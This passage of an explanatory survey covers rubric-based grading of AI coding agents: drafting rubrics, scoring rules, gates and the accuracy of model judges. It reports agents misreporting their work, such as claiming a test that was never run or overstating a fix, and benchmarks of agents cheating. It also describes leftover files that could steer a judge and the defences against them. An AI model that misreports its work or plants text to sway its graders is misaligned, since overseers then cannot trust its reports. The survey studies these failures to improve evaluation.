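The instructions describe over-specification as "the main cause of underrating correct patches". The agent must not require a specific function name, variable name or formula if others would work. Unless the description says where a change must go, the agent should write the question so that any reasonable location counts. To decide whether something is a must-have, the agent considers whether a patch without it could still be correct. If it could, the weight can't be 3. New tests and changelog entries never get a weight above 1.

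Gerek and colleagues started from a handwritten version of these rules and used a program to propose revisions. They chose the version, out of 16, whose rubrics were best at giving full marks to patches that passed the benchmark's tests and lower marks to the rest. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, so the faulty tests in both benchmarks may have influenced the choice.

Writing a rubric with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent cost a median of $0.25 and at most $0.61. Without prompt caching, a discount for text that the model has already processed, the median would have been $1.16. Raghavendra and colleagues paid a similar average of $0.245, half of what they paid for an agent to write tests. Scale Labs notes that writing the rubric takes a frontier model but only has to be done once per task, and a much lighter model can do the grading.

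The new instructions haven't eliminated over-specification. In one Django rubric, two questions describe the mechanism of the developers' fix, though the agent had never seen it. Another question in the same rubric caught a real error that the tests had missed. Among patches that passed all their tests, those that resembled the reference patch scored 0.872 on average, and the others scored 0.777. The gap was widest on the file-change questions. Over-specified questions would explain the gap, although some of the patches that didn't resemble the reference may also have had flaws that the tests missed.

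### What human revision adds

Gerek and colleagues used the agent's questions without human review. Shi and colleagues had measured the effect of such a review a year earlier, on bugs that automatic tools had found in Google's code.

They first checked how well experts agree without a common rubric. Three of them each wrote their own rubrics for five bugs and judged 52 patches. Their agreement was only 0.31 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When two of them used the same rubric, agreement was between 0.53 and 0.84. The three then analysed their disagreements and settled on a template covering the cause of the bug, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions.

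For the main experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used each bug's report and reference patch to draft rubrics for 50 bugs. One engineer revised each draft and another checked the revisions. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting things. In 31 rubrics they removed demands that weren't essential to the fix, such as a general requirement that changes be minimal. In 10 they loosened questions that only the reference patch's approach could satisfy, and in 9 they corrected factual errors, such as a wrong explanation of the bug.

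Three people then judged 115 patches with the revised rubrics and settled their differences by discussion. Shi and colleagues compared these verdicts with those of a model judge, giving the judge different materials in each run.

| What the judge received | Agreement with people (kappa), all 115 patches | Agreement on the 81 patches where people were unanimous | Share of valid patches accepted, all 115 patches |
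|---|---|---|---|
| Revised rubric | 0.57 | 0.75 | 93% |
| Unrevised draft | 0.38 | 0.52 | 66% |
| Unrevised draft, written without the template | 0.29 | 0.33 | 82% |
| Reference patch and no rubric | 0.39 | 0.44 | 84% |

On the full set, the unrevised draft was no better than showing the judge the reference patch, and it led the judge to reject a third of the valid patches. After revision, the judge rejected 7% of them. This drop is consistent with the engineers' deletion of needless demands, since each one gives the judge another reason to reject a good patch.

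The comparison is biased toward the revised rubrics, though. The human graders had used them to reach their own verdicts, so a judge given the same text would tend to agree with the graders even if some of the revisions were poor. The drafts also came from a 2025 model that was shown the reference patch. A newer model that never sees the patch might need less correction.

The engineers added something to only 3 of the 50 drafts, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the drafts were wordy rather than incomplete. But a reviewer who reads a draft will notice a bad question more easily than a missing one. Gerek and colleagues make this point about their own rubrics and suggest that experts list the requirements independently before anyone compares the two lists.

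### The part of the rubric that matters most

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, took rubrics apart to test which parts most deserve an evaluator's limited time, although the rubrics were for examinations instead of code. Two fairly cheap models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and also graded the answers. With the full rubric, the choice among these six judges accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores.

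Lin then removed the marking criteria and their levels from 12 of the questions but kept the official answers. Reliability, the share of variation that reflects real differences between answers, was 0.880 before and 0.888 after. When Lin removed the official answers as well, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The judges could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question they could work out themselves. But they gave nearly everyone similar marks on questions they could only check against the official answer.

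No human marked these answers, so the study measures whether models agree, not whether they are right. Examinations also differ from programming because the official answer is often the only correct one. The closest equivalent in programming is the reference patch, and Shi and colleagues' judge did much worse with the patch alone than with a revised rubric. The first study's finding is more likely to apply to a reference answer for each decision point that spells out the alternatives. For Q1, an evaluator would do better to specify the conditions under which bcrypt passes than to write a five-level scale for hashing quality.

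## Turning the answers into a score

Once the judge has answered the eight questions, the evaluator still has to combine the verdicts. Suppose three agents have attempted the token task.

| Attempt | What the agent did | Questions failed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Switched the login code to hashes but left the old column of readable tokens in the database | Q3 |
| B | Completed a working migration, but deleted the old column while running code still needed it, gave no warning that this was irreversible, and reported a test it never ran | Q4, Q7, Q8 |
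| C | Stored bcrypt hashes and tried to find each incoming token by its hash, which bcrypt's salt makes impossible | Q1, Q2, Q6 |

### The weighted average

A common score is the share of questions that the attempt satisfies, with important questions counting for more:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the attempt satisfies question i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the question's weight. For the token task, the evaluator gives Q1, Q2, Q3 and Q6 a weight of 3 each, because the migration has failed without them. Q4 and Q5 get 2 each, and Q7 and Q8 get 1 each, for a total of 18. Attempt A loses 3 points and scores 15/18 = 0.83. B loses 4 and scores 14/18 = 0.78, and C scores 9/18 = 0.50.

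A comes first, even though it leaves every customer's token where a thief can read it, which is the problem the owners wanted to solve. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) warns that when all questions have equal weight, several minor ones can together outweigh an essential one. Unequal weights make this less likely but can't rule it out. If Q3 had a weight of 5, B would lead A by 0.80 to 0.75, but an attempt that failed Q5 as well as B's three questions would score 0.70, below A.

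Even experts find weights hard to set. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each question was. The weights and ratings agreed only loosely on average, and in 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, questions the panel rated less necessary tended to have more weight.

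The formula also needs a rule for questions that don't apply. A's agent earned the point for Q7 by warning the owners that the change was irreversible, but nothing irreversible has happened while the readable tokens remain. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, leaves inapplicable questions out of both sums. Without Q7, A would score 14/17 = 0.82. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes grading software that also allows negative weights for faults. The software subtracts these penalties from the points earned, divides by the total of the positive weights and keeps the result between 0 and 1.

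### Passing the average up a tree

PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues, arranges each rubric as a tree. The judge gives each leaf a 1 or a 0. Each entry above the leaves gets the weighted average of the entries directly beneath it, and the top entry's score is the score of the attempt. An entry's weight reflects its importance relative to the other entries under the same parent, not necessarily its difficulty.

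The eight token questions could form three branches of equal weight: whether customers can log in (Q1, Q2, Q6), whether the plain text is gone (Q3, Q5), and whether the agent prepared the owners for the change (Q4, Q7, Q8). A earns 2 of the 5 points in the second branch and full marks in the other two, so it scores (1 + 0.4 + 1)/3 = 0.80. B and C each earn no points in one branch and full marks in the other two, so each scores 0.67.

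C scores higher than before because its three failures are all in one branch, which counts for only a third of the score. It now ties with B, even though C locks every customer out. The change in scores comes entirely from the branch weights. If each branch had the combined weight of its questions (9, 5 and 4), the tree would give the same scores as the flat list.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared flat and tree-shaped scoring using the same questions and verdicts, and found no consistent advantage for the tree. It concludes that the design of the questions matters more than the averaging method. But it compared only averaging methods, so it doesn't show whether to use an average or a gate.

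### Gating questions

Unlike a gate, an average lets success on other questions make up for a failed gating question. In the token task, the gating questions are the four with a weight of 3, and only B passes them all.

A gate can stand alone or be combined with an average. *Bank-World* multiplies the two, so an attempt scores S if it passes the gate and zero if it doesn't. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, does something similar in a task where the agent programs a cutting machine. The program must first pass a check that the tool won't collide with or gouge the part. If the program fails, the attempt scores zero, however closely the simulated part matches the right shape.

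Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, use a milder rule for most of their 100 coding tasks. If an attempt fails a must-pass question, its score can't exceed a cap, for example 0.60. They reserve zero for violations such as changing the repository's own tests, and only 14 of the tasks have a rule of that kind. The token attempts score as follows under each method:

| Attempt | Weighted average | Gate alone | Average, or zero if the gate fails | Average, capped at 0.60 if the gate fails |
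|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | Fail | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.78 | Pass | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.50 | Fail | 0 | 0.50 |

The cap puts B first and still separates A from C, which can help a developer trying to improve both agents. But the size of the cap is arbitrary, and the gap between A and B depends on it.

B's pass doesn't mean the owners should deploy it as it stands. Deploying it would cause an outage without warning, and B's report describes a test that never happened. An evaluator who thinks a false report is disqualifying should make Q8 a gating question, and then none of the three attempts would pass. The choice of gating questions therefore matters at least as much as the formula.

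### How sudo L7 decides what passes

sudo L7 makes this choice with a severity label on each question. The labels depend on what would happen if an attempt failed the question.

| Severity | Meaning | Questions | Gating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crux | The point of the task (at most two per task) | 69 | Yes |
| Critical | Missing it sinks the work | 305 | Yes |
| Major | Missing it may sink the work | 632 | No |
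| Minor | Worth getting right but rarely decisive | 191 | No |
| None | Extra credit for going beyond the request | 90 | No |

This gives 374 gating questions among the 1,287, or about six for each of the 60 tasks. The judge can answer pass, partial or fail, and a partial on a gating question counts as a failure. The judge isn't shown the severities. A program applies them afterwards, so Heiner and colleagues can try a different scoring rule on the same verdicts without running the judge again.

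Of the gating questions, 203 (54%) concern something other than functional correctness (whether the requested feature works), such as whether the agent checked its work or noticed a risk the user hadn't mentioned. Truthful reporting is the strictest category, with 66 of its 90 questions gating. In this benchmark, Q8 would probably be a gating question and B would fail.

One task asks the agent to make the fraud labels in a training dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of the problems than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it failed because it began its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed, added checks to expose the remaining problems and said what it couldn't fix without the real data. A weighted average might well have put Opus ahead. Heiner and colleagues defend the strict rule by comparing the agent to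 a coworker, whose one overstated claim would make a reviewer doubt the rest of the report.

A model's pass rate is the share of its attempts that pass, averaged over the tasks. These were the leading results on 13 November 2026:

| Model | Attempts passed, out of 180 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 94 | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91 | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83 | 46.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 33.9% |
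| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | 32.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 31.1% |
| 13 other models | 17–34 | 9.4–18.9% |

An agent that passes about half of its tasks may still succeed on a much higher share of single questions. If a task has six gating questions and an agent satisfies each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it passes 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. Real failures tend to occur together, so the best model's rate per question could be somewhat lower than 90%. Because failing one gating question fails the whole task, a few wrong verdicts by the judge can change many results.

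The pass rates are also reported to more decimal places than their precision justifies. Each model attempted each of the 60 tasks three times, for a total of 180 attempts. The usual 95% margin for a pass rate p from n independent attempts is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a pass rate of 50%, this gives ±7.3 points for 180 attempts. But attempts at the same task aren't independent, because they share its difficulty. If all three always had the same result, the second and third would add no information, and the margin would be ±12.7 points, the same as for 60 attempts. The true margin is somewhere between the two, but the leaderboard doesn't publish the per-task results needed to calculate it.

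At most 6.1 points separate the top three models, so their order could easily be due to chance. Fable 5.2 leads its predecessor, Fable 5.1, by 20 points, which is more than even the cautious margin of 17.3 points for a difference between two models. Gaps exceed this margin in 78 of the 171 possible pairs on the leaderboard.

### FrontierCode's blocking questions

FrontierCode also combines a gate with an average. The maintainers who write its questions mark some as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. An attempt that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other attempt scores the weighted average of all the questions. Cognition reports this score alongside a pass rate, which is the share of attempts that pass every blocker.

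A blocker can test how the code is structured, even when the structure doesn't affect the program's output. One task asks for a single function through which a C++ program prints all its warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and sent the others straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes the function, for instance to send warnings to a file, the change will affect only the first line. A blocker requires the whole message to go through the function, so these attempts score zero.

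The maintainer has a good reason, and the request did say to use the function for every warning. Another maintainer might still merge the patch and correct the remaining lines afterwards. Under this scoring rule, that difference of opinion decides the whole score, and the patch gets the same score as one that doesn't work at all.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps the rule and has 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5%, while the open-weight model Kimi K3's fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Extra blockers would make weaker models' scores drop further if those models miss more of them. But the new tasks are also larger, with reference patches that change 89% more lines on average, so the drops can't be attributed to the gate alone.

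### One mistake, several failed questions

Attempt C lost half of its score for one mistake, choosing a hash that the service can't search for. The weighted average counts each question as separate evidence, and Chen and colleagues' definition of a rubric includes mutually independent criteria. But Q1, Q2 and Q6 aren't independent, because an attempt with C's hash fails all three.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) measured such overlaps by looking for pairs of questions whose verdicts were still correlated after controlling for the overall quality of the response. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, the share that were still correlated was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than expected by chance.

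Overlap also means that one error by the judge can count several times in the score. In a Django task, the correct fix is one line that sets the default permissions for uploaded files, and several of the rubric's questions depend on that line. Gerek and colleagues found four patches that made only this change. The judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24.

One remedy is to prevent overlap when writing the questions. Under the instructions in *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents with rubrics, two questions measure the same thing if one observable mistake would fail both. Applied strictly, this rule would remove Q2 or Q6, since C's mistake fails both. But an agent that hashed only new tokens could pass Q6 and fail Q2, so both questions should stay. A better test for the token rubric is whether the two questions nearly always fail together.

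Another remedy is to keep the questions and tell the judge to penalize each defect only once. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which grades coding agents on several dimensions of quality, tells its judge not to penalize the same defect under more than one dimension. *AgentLens* (2026) has its judge list an agent's errors and count repeated errors with the same root cause as one error, with a multiplier for how often it occurred.

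If the judge marked C down for its mistake only on Q1, C would score 15/18 = 0.83, the same as A and more than B. That score would count C's mistakes fairly but understate the damage, because nobody can log in. Counting a defect once makes sense only if the question it is counted under has enough weight. The gate avoids this problem because an attempt fails whether it misses one gating question or three.

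*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* proposes a statistical remedy, giving less weight to questions whose verdicts are correlated. An evaluator needs many graded attempts to estimate the correlations. In the comparison in *From Structure to Validity*, this scheme brought no consistent improvement either.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, address the opposite error, in which an attempt gets credit for one question although it has failed another that the first depends on. Their method, GEAR, starts with a map of these dependencies, which stays the same for every response to a given task. It then reduces the credit for each question whose condition isn't met:

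credit for question i = pᵢ × Π (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the judge's score for question i, between 0 and 1. The product runs over the questions j that question i depends on, and qⱼ is the credit for question j after any reduction. λⱼᵢ is the share of question i's credit that remains if question j gets no credit. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when question i makes sense only if question j is satisfied. The final score is the weighted average of the adjusted credits.

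Q7 is an example of the last kind, because a warning that the change is irreversible makes sense only if the agent has removed the plain text. A failed Q3, so its credit for Q7 becomes 1 × (0 + 1 × 0) = 0. Its score falls to 14/18 = 0.78, level with B. (This is lower than the 0.82 above because GEAR leaves the weight of Q7 in the total.)

GEAR makes C's score worse. C earned 2 points on Q4 for a careful order of deployment, which is worth little if no customer can log in afterwards. With Q6 as a strong prerequisite of Q4, those 2 points become 0.4, and C's score falls from 0.50 to 7.4/18 = 0.41. GEAR can only reduce the credit for a question with a positive weight, so it restores none of the points from the triple loss.

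Lv and colleagues tested GEAR by using its scores as rewards to train two small language models, which they then evaluated on medical, legal and writing tasks. They compared GEAR with the ordinary weighted average and with a method that removed all credit for a question whose condition failed, much like the stricter of the two counts in DevAI.

| Model trained | Weighted average | All credit removed | GEAR |
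|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Removing all the credit did worse than ignoring the dependencies. Lv and colleagues argue that the rule is brittle when the judge is unreliable, since one wrong verdict removes credit the response deserved. None of the tasks involved coding agents, and a better reward for training isn't necessarily a more accurate grade. For a rubric of eight questions, an evaluator can get most of the benefit by writing the condition into the reference answer, so that Q7 doesn't apply if the plain text is still there.

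### When to use an average and when to use a gate

An average is the better choice for tracking partial progress. PaperBench's leaves for code and completed runs serve this purpose, because they let scores rise before any agent can match a paper's results. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, four of the seven models earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so a score that counted nothing else would barely distinguish them. With partial credit they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three. (Full credit is a harsher standard than a gate, because it requires success on the minor questions too.)

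An average of partial scores also usually needs fewer attempts than a pass rate to reach the same margin of error. For a given mean, scores between 0 and 1 vary most when every score is either 0 or 1, as they are in a pass rate.

A gate suits a decision about whether to ship. The owners of the web service have to deploy the migration or hold it back, so they need to know whether it has any fault they couldn't accept. A's score of 0.83 doesn't show that A failed at its main purpose. A gate shows directly whether there is such a fault, if the evaluator has chosen the gating questions well.

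The two measures can rank the same models differently. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Opus 5.5 has a pass rate of 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, but Astra has the higher average score, 73.1% against 71.6%. The difference in pass rate is one task out of 122, so it would be unwise to choose a model because of it.

An evaluator who keeps the separate verdicts can calculate both. sudo L7 ranks models by pass rate but also produces a severity-weighted score with credit for partial progress. For the token task, the useful result to send the owners is B's pass together with its three failures, because they could then fix the deployment order and run the missing test before deleting anything.

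## Letting a model answer the questions

The scores in the previous section all depend on the judge's verdicts being right. The judge is usually a language model because people take too long. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at replicating a paper. The work is exhausting, so people make mistakes too. In informal trials for *AgentLens*, people compared pairs of long coding transcripts, and a model seemed to agree with them at least as often as they agreed with one another.

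### What each kind of judge can see

The cheapest design is a single call to a model. Gerek and colleagues give the model the task description, the patch and all the questions, and it returns every verdict at once. The model has no tools and can't open the repository. They withhold the questions' weights so that these can't sway the verdicts. Each patch costs about half a cent to grade. When they graded 400 patches five times each to check stability, 4.8% of the verdicts changed at least once. When they let the model reason for longer, it used about ten times as many output tokens and 6.9% of the verdicts changed, but this doesn't show which setting is more accurate.

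Such a judge can answer Q1 in the token task, since the hashing code is in the patch, but it can't answer Q5. An agent that overlooked the log wouldn't have edited it, so the patch wouldn't include the file the judge needs to see.

PaperBench's judge answers one question per call and is given more of the code. It ranks the submission's files by relevance and reads only the top ten, along with the paper and the rubric, so it misses evidence in any other file. Repeating this text for every question took about 50 million input tokens per submission, and grading each one cost about $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini.

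A judge can also be an agent. In sudo L7, Heiner and colleagues use GPT-6 Sol as the judge. It reads the transcript, searches the repository, runs the code and, in some tasks, opens the application in a browser. It must cite evidence for each verdict, such as a file or command output. In the token task, it could send a request with an old token and find the stray line break that most readers of the code would miss.

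| Design | What the judge sees | Token questions it can answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call on the patch | The request and the patch | Q1, Q4 and part of Q3 | Unchanged files, the code's behaviour, the final report |
| One call per question with selected files | Up to ten files, plus logs if someone has run the code | The same, and Q5 if the right files are among the ten | Files outside the selection, the agent's messages |
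| One call per question with the transcript | The agent's messages, commands and output | Q7, Q8 and whatever else the transcript happens to show | Behaviour that the agent never tested |
| An agent that runs the code | The repository, the transcript and the results of its own checks | All eight | Conditions that its test environment can't reproduce |

A judge working in the agent's own environment may be affected by something the agent left there, such as an instruction file that the judge's software would normally follow, a program still running in the background, or test output that imitates the grading instructions. Heiner and colleagues ignore these instruction files, stop leftover programs, and label the test output so that the judge can't mistake it for instructions.

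A judge that reads transcripts also has to distinguish what the agent did from what it intended to do. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tells its judges to separate tests the agent planned from tests it ran. Q8 depends on this distinction, since an agent may announce a test, never run it and then report that it passed.

A program can answer some questions without a model. *Agents' Last Exam* uses a program wherever it can, and otherwise asks the model one narrow question at a time. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office work, has coding agents turn the rubric's questions into checking code. Experts then inspect the code and compare its results with their own scores, item by item. For the token task, a short script could answer Q2 and Q6 by sending requests with old, new and invalid tokens.

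### Four judges compared

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, tested how much the design matters by comparing four judges on 2,464 questions from 24 investment-banking tasks. Two bankers answered every question independently and agreed on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements. A second comparison used 396 questions from 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a schedule.

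| Judge | How it gets its evidence | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | Reads the transcript, one call per question | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Archipelago | Reads text extracted from the changed files, one call per question | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Finds and reads files in a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |
| Gandalf | Works as an agent in the original environment and chooses its own steps | 9.2% | 5.3% |

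Gandalf made the fewest errors in both, but Dücker and colleagues built it themselves. In banking, Gandalf was only 1.9 percentage points better than a judge that just read the transcript. Archipelago did much worse on the assistant tasks, where the text of the changed files is poor evidence for questions such as whether the agent had sent a message.

All four judges had trouble tracing a figure across several files, with error rates from 14.1% to 28.8%. Gandalf did slightly worse at this than the two judges that only read text. Q5 is similarly difficult because the judge has to follow the plain-text tokens from the database into the admin page, the log and the export job.

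The choice of model also mattered, and the newest didn't score highest. Dücker and colleagues measured how well Gandalf detected unmet requirements with F1, which combines the share of real faults a judge finds with the share of its reported faults that are real. Gandalf scored 0.892 with GPT-5.4, 0.883 with the much cheaper GPT-5.4-Mini and 0.849 with the more recent GPT-6.1 Sol. An evaluator should therefore test several models on a sample of the rubric's own questions. None of these tasks involved programming, where an agent might well gain a bigger advantage from running the code.

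### How accurate judges are on coding work

PaperBench came with an early test of model judges, called JudgeEval. Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared their grades with the models'. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83, against 0.49 for random guessing. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, compared with $66 for o3-mini. In 2025 they considered o3-mini good enough to use as their judge, though they acknowledged that it was less accurate than an expert.

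*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test with newer models. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each consisting of an agent's output, one question about it and a human label. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports and 843 coding. In a coding case, the judge reads a whole transcript, which averages 49,400 tokens and can reach 180 turns, but it can't run anything itself.

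Two groups of annotators labelled every case separately and agreed on 90.4% of them. Peng and colleagues then settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours in total.

The coding labels are lopsided, with 698 satisfied questions and 145 unsatisfied ones, so a judge that always answered yes would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of satisfied questions that the judge passes and the share of unsatisfied questions that it fails. They calculate this for each of four categories and take the mean. The always-yes judge would score 50.

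| What the question concerns | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested outcome | 86.4 | 84.7 | 86.5 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| Planning and progress | 92.6 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 81.4 | 87.8 |
| Tool use | 89.7 | 90.3 | 81.8 | 85.8 | 72.1 |
| System and project rules | 88.9 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 86.0 |
| Mean of the four | 89.4 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 83.0 |

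The human reference is 90.5, barely above the best model. It is the mean of 94.8 for the hired annotators and 86.2 for the internal group, so GPT-5.4 did better than one group of people and worse than the other. The comparison also favored people, because wherever the two groups agreed, their shared answer became the official one, even if both were wrong.

Small gaps between the models mean little, because there are so few unsatisfied questions that each one a judge wrongly passes lowers that judge's score by about a third of a point on average. GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini equals eight or nine such errors.

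The benchmark probably also makes judging look somewhat easier than it is, because Peng and colleagues removed questions that were ambiguous or that the evidence couldn't settle. These made up about 6% of the original set, and an ordinary rubric may still contain questions like them.

### Two ways of getting it wrong

Peng and colleagues read the leading models' mistakes and found two main types. In the first, the judge treats partial evidence as enough. One agent had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys or mention this rule to the user. When the user asked for a key, the agent refused and cited the rule as its reason. Asked whether the agent had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions, the judge wrongly answered yes because the agent had kept the key secret.

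In the second type of mistake, the judge adds a requirement that the question doesn't contain, such as particular wording or an explanation nobody requested. On Q7, a judge might fail an agent that wrote "you won't be able to recover the old tokens" because it didn't use the word "irreversible". On Q5, a judge might make the first type of mistake by passing an agent that dealt with the admin page but not the log.

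Telling a model in general terms to be stricter or more lenient does not reliably help. Peng and colleagues tried both with six models on a fifth of the benchmark. Telling the models to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Telling them to accept equivalent wording lowered the scores of five of the six. It is safer to state in each reference answer what counts, as the note on bcrypt does for Q1.

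Some questions are also harder for judges because the evidence is spread out. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models' answers with human labels on 200 attempts by coding agents. The models agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had read certain files. They did worse on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action in a long log.

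### Combining judges, questions and votes

Strong judges tend to make different mistakes. GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked a missing step. On coding, the average overlap between two of these models' errors was only 20.6%. That is still more than chance would produce. Two judges that each erred at random on 12% of cases would have an overlap of about 6% to 12%, depending on how you count it, so some questions must be hard for all of them.

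An evaluator can use these differences by having several models judge the same work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* uses three judges from different developers, followed by an adjudicator that is given their labels and reasons but not told which model wrote them. The adjudicator also re-examines the evidence and can add something that all three judges missed.

However, the judges on a panel can agree and still be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, used two judges that agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled a small set of runs, most of them chosen for difficulty. The judges agreed on 23 of these, but their answer matched the human label in only 18 of the 23.

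Putting several questions into one call saves money but can make the answers much less accurate. Peng and colleagues found that all six models they tested did worse on coding transcripts when a call contained four or five questions instead of one, often by more than ten points. For research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, the effect was small and mixed. The six models didn't include GPT-5.4, and the sample had only about 170 coding cases, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

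The loss probably depends on how much the judge must read and whether it can look things up again. Gerek and colleagues put about ten questions in each call, but their judge reads a patch often only a few lines long. Dücker and colleagues gave Gandalf between 4 and 64 questions per session, and its F1 stayed between 0.858 and 0.880, with the best result at 16. Sessions of four questions cost 2.8 times as much as sessions of 16 and were no more accurate. An agent can reopen a file for each question, whereas a judge limited to a single call must answer them all from one reading.

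Another option is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority answer. In RuVerBench this helped more with coding than with research reports, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. Voting reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when the judge misreads the question the same way every time. If a judge errs at random 10% of the time, the majority of three votes is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). For the judge used by Gerek and colleagues, 4.8% of verdicts varied between runs, so voting could affect at most that share.

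### Engineers disagree as well

A model can't be expected to match engineers more closely than they match each other. Heiner and colleagues had two software engineers answer the same questions about attempts at five tasks, which gave 293 verdicts to compare. The second engineer agreed with the first on 85% of them. Gemini 4 Argon also agreed with the first engineer on 85%, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on 86%. The margins of error, five to eight points, are too wide to rank the second engineer and the three models.

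The second engineer didn't see the first one's answers. But whenever all three models agreed, both engineers saw the models' verdict before giving their own. This probably made the engineers agree more often with each other and with the models. The study also leaves out GPT-6 Sol, the judge that grades the leaderboard. Heiner and colleagues chose it after a separate internal comparison, in which it did about as well as the leading models at a much lower price.

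GPT-6 Sol comes from the same developer as two models on the leaderboard, and model judges sometimes score their own text higher. Both models rank below the top three, which are all from Anthropic, so this bias can't explain which models lead.

### What wrong verdicts do to a gate

A judge's errors can lower a pass rate much more than an average score. If an attempt must pass all six gating questions, and the judge wrongly fails good work on each one 10% of the time, independently, a perfect attempt passes only 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. Its average score would still be about 0.90. An agent's own errors lower its pass rate in the same way.

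Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on sudo L7, passes about as often. If the judge made errors at that rate there, we couldn't tell this model from a perfect agent by its pass rate. The actual rate is unknown, because the label study counts wrong passes and wrong failures together and isn't limited to gating questions. The errors may also cluster, because a judge that misunderstands the task may wrongly fail several questions at once. If all six errors always occurred together, a perfect attempt would pass 90% of the time.

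In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, the judge agreed with human annotators on 89.9% of 278 verdicts. It wrongly failed 16 of the 202 questions that the annotators passed (7.9%) and wrongly passed 12 of the 76 that they failed (15.8%). If errors are independent, a judge that wrongly fails 7.9% of questions would pass a perfect attempt at a task with six gating questions 61% of the time.

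An attempt with one real fault on a gating question passes about 10% of the time, because the judge must miss the fault and make no mistake on the other five questions (0.158 × 0.921⁵). This judge is more likely to miss a fault than to invent one, but with the gate, its errors mostly cause good attempts to fail. The percentages depend on the sample, which *ShellBench* selected partly by the judge's verdict. If the sample includes more failing verdicts than usual, the 7.9% rate of invented faults is too high and the 15.8% rate of missed faults is too low.

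To pass 95% of perfect attempts on six gating questions, a judge must keep its rate of wrong "no" answers below 0.9% on each question. No judge described here comes close to that. Having a person recheck every "no" on a gating question takes less work than building a better judge. The annotators for *ShellBench* confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 failures, so one failure in five was wrong. On safety questions, they confirmed only 10 of 17 failures. Rechecking failures corrects the ones that were wrong, but it can't catch faults the judge missed.

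### Calibrating the judge

To calibrate a judge, an evaluator compares its verdicts with trusted human ones and adjusts its instructions. *Trace2Eval*, which grades software on 11 dimensions from 0 to 2, does this in a useful order:

1. Two annotators grade the same pieces of work independently and write down their reasons.
2. The team compares the grades, rewrites any part of the rubric that the annotators understood differently and has them grade again until they agree well.
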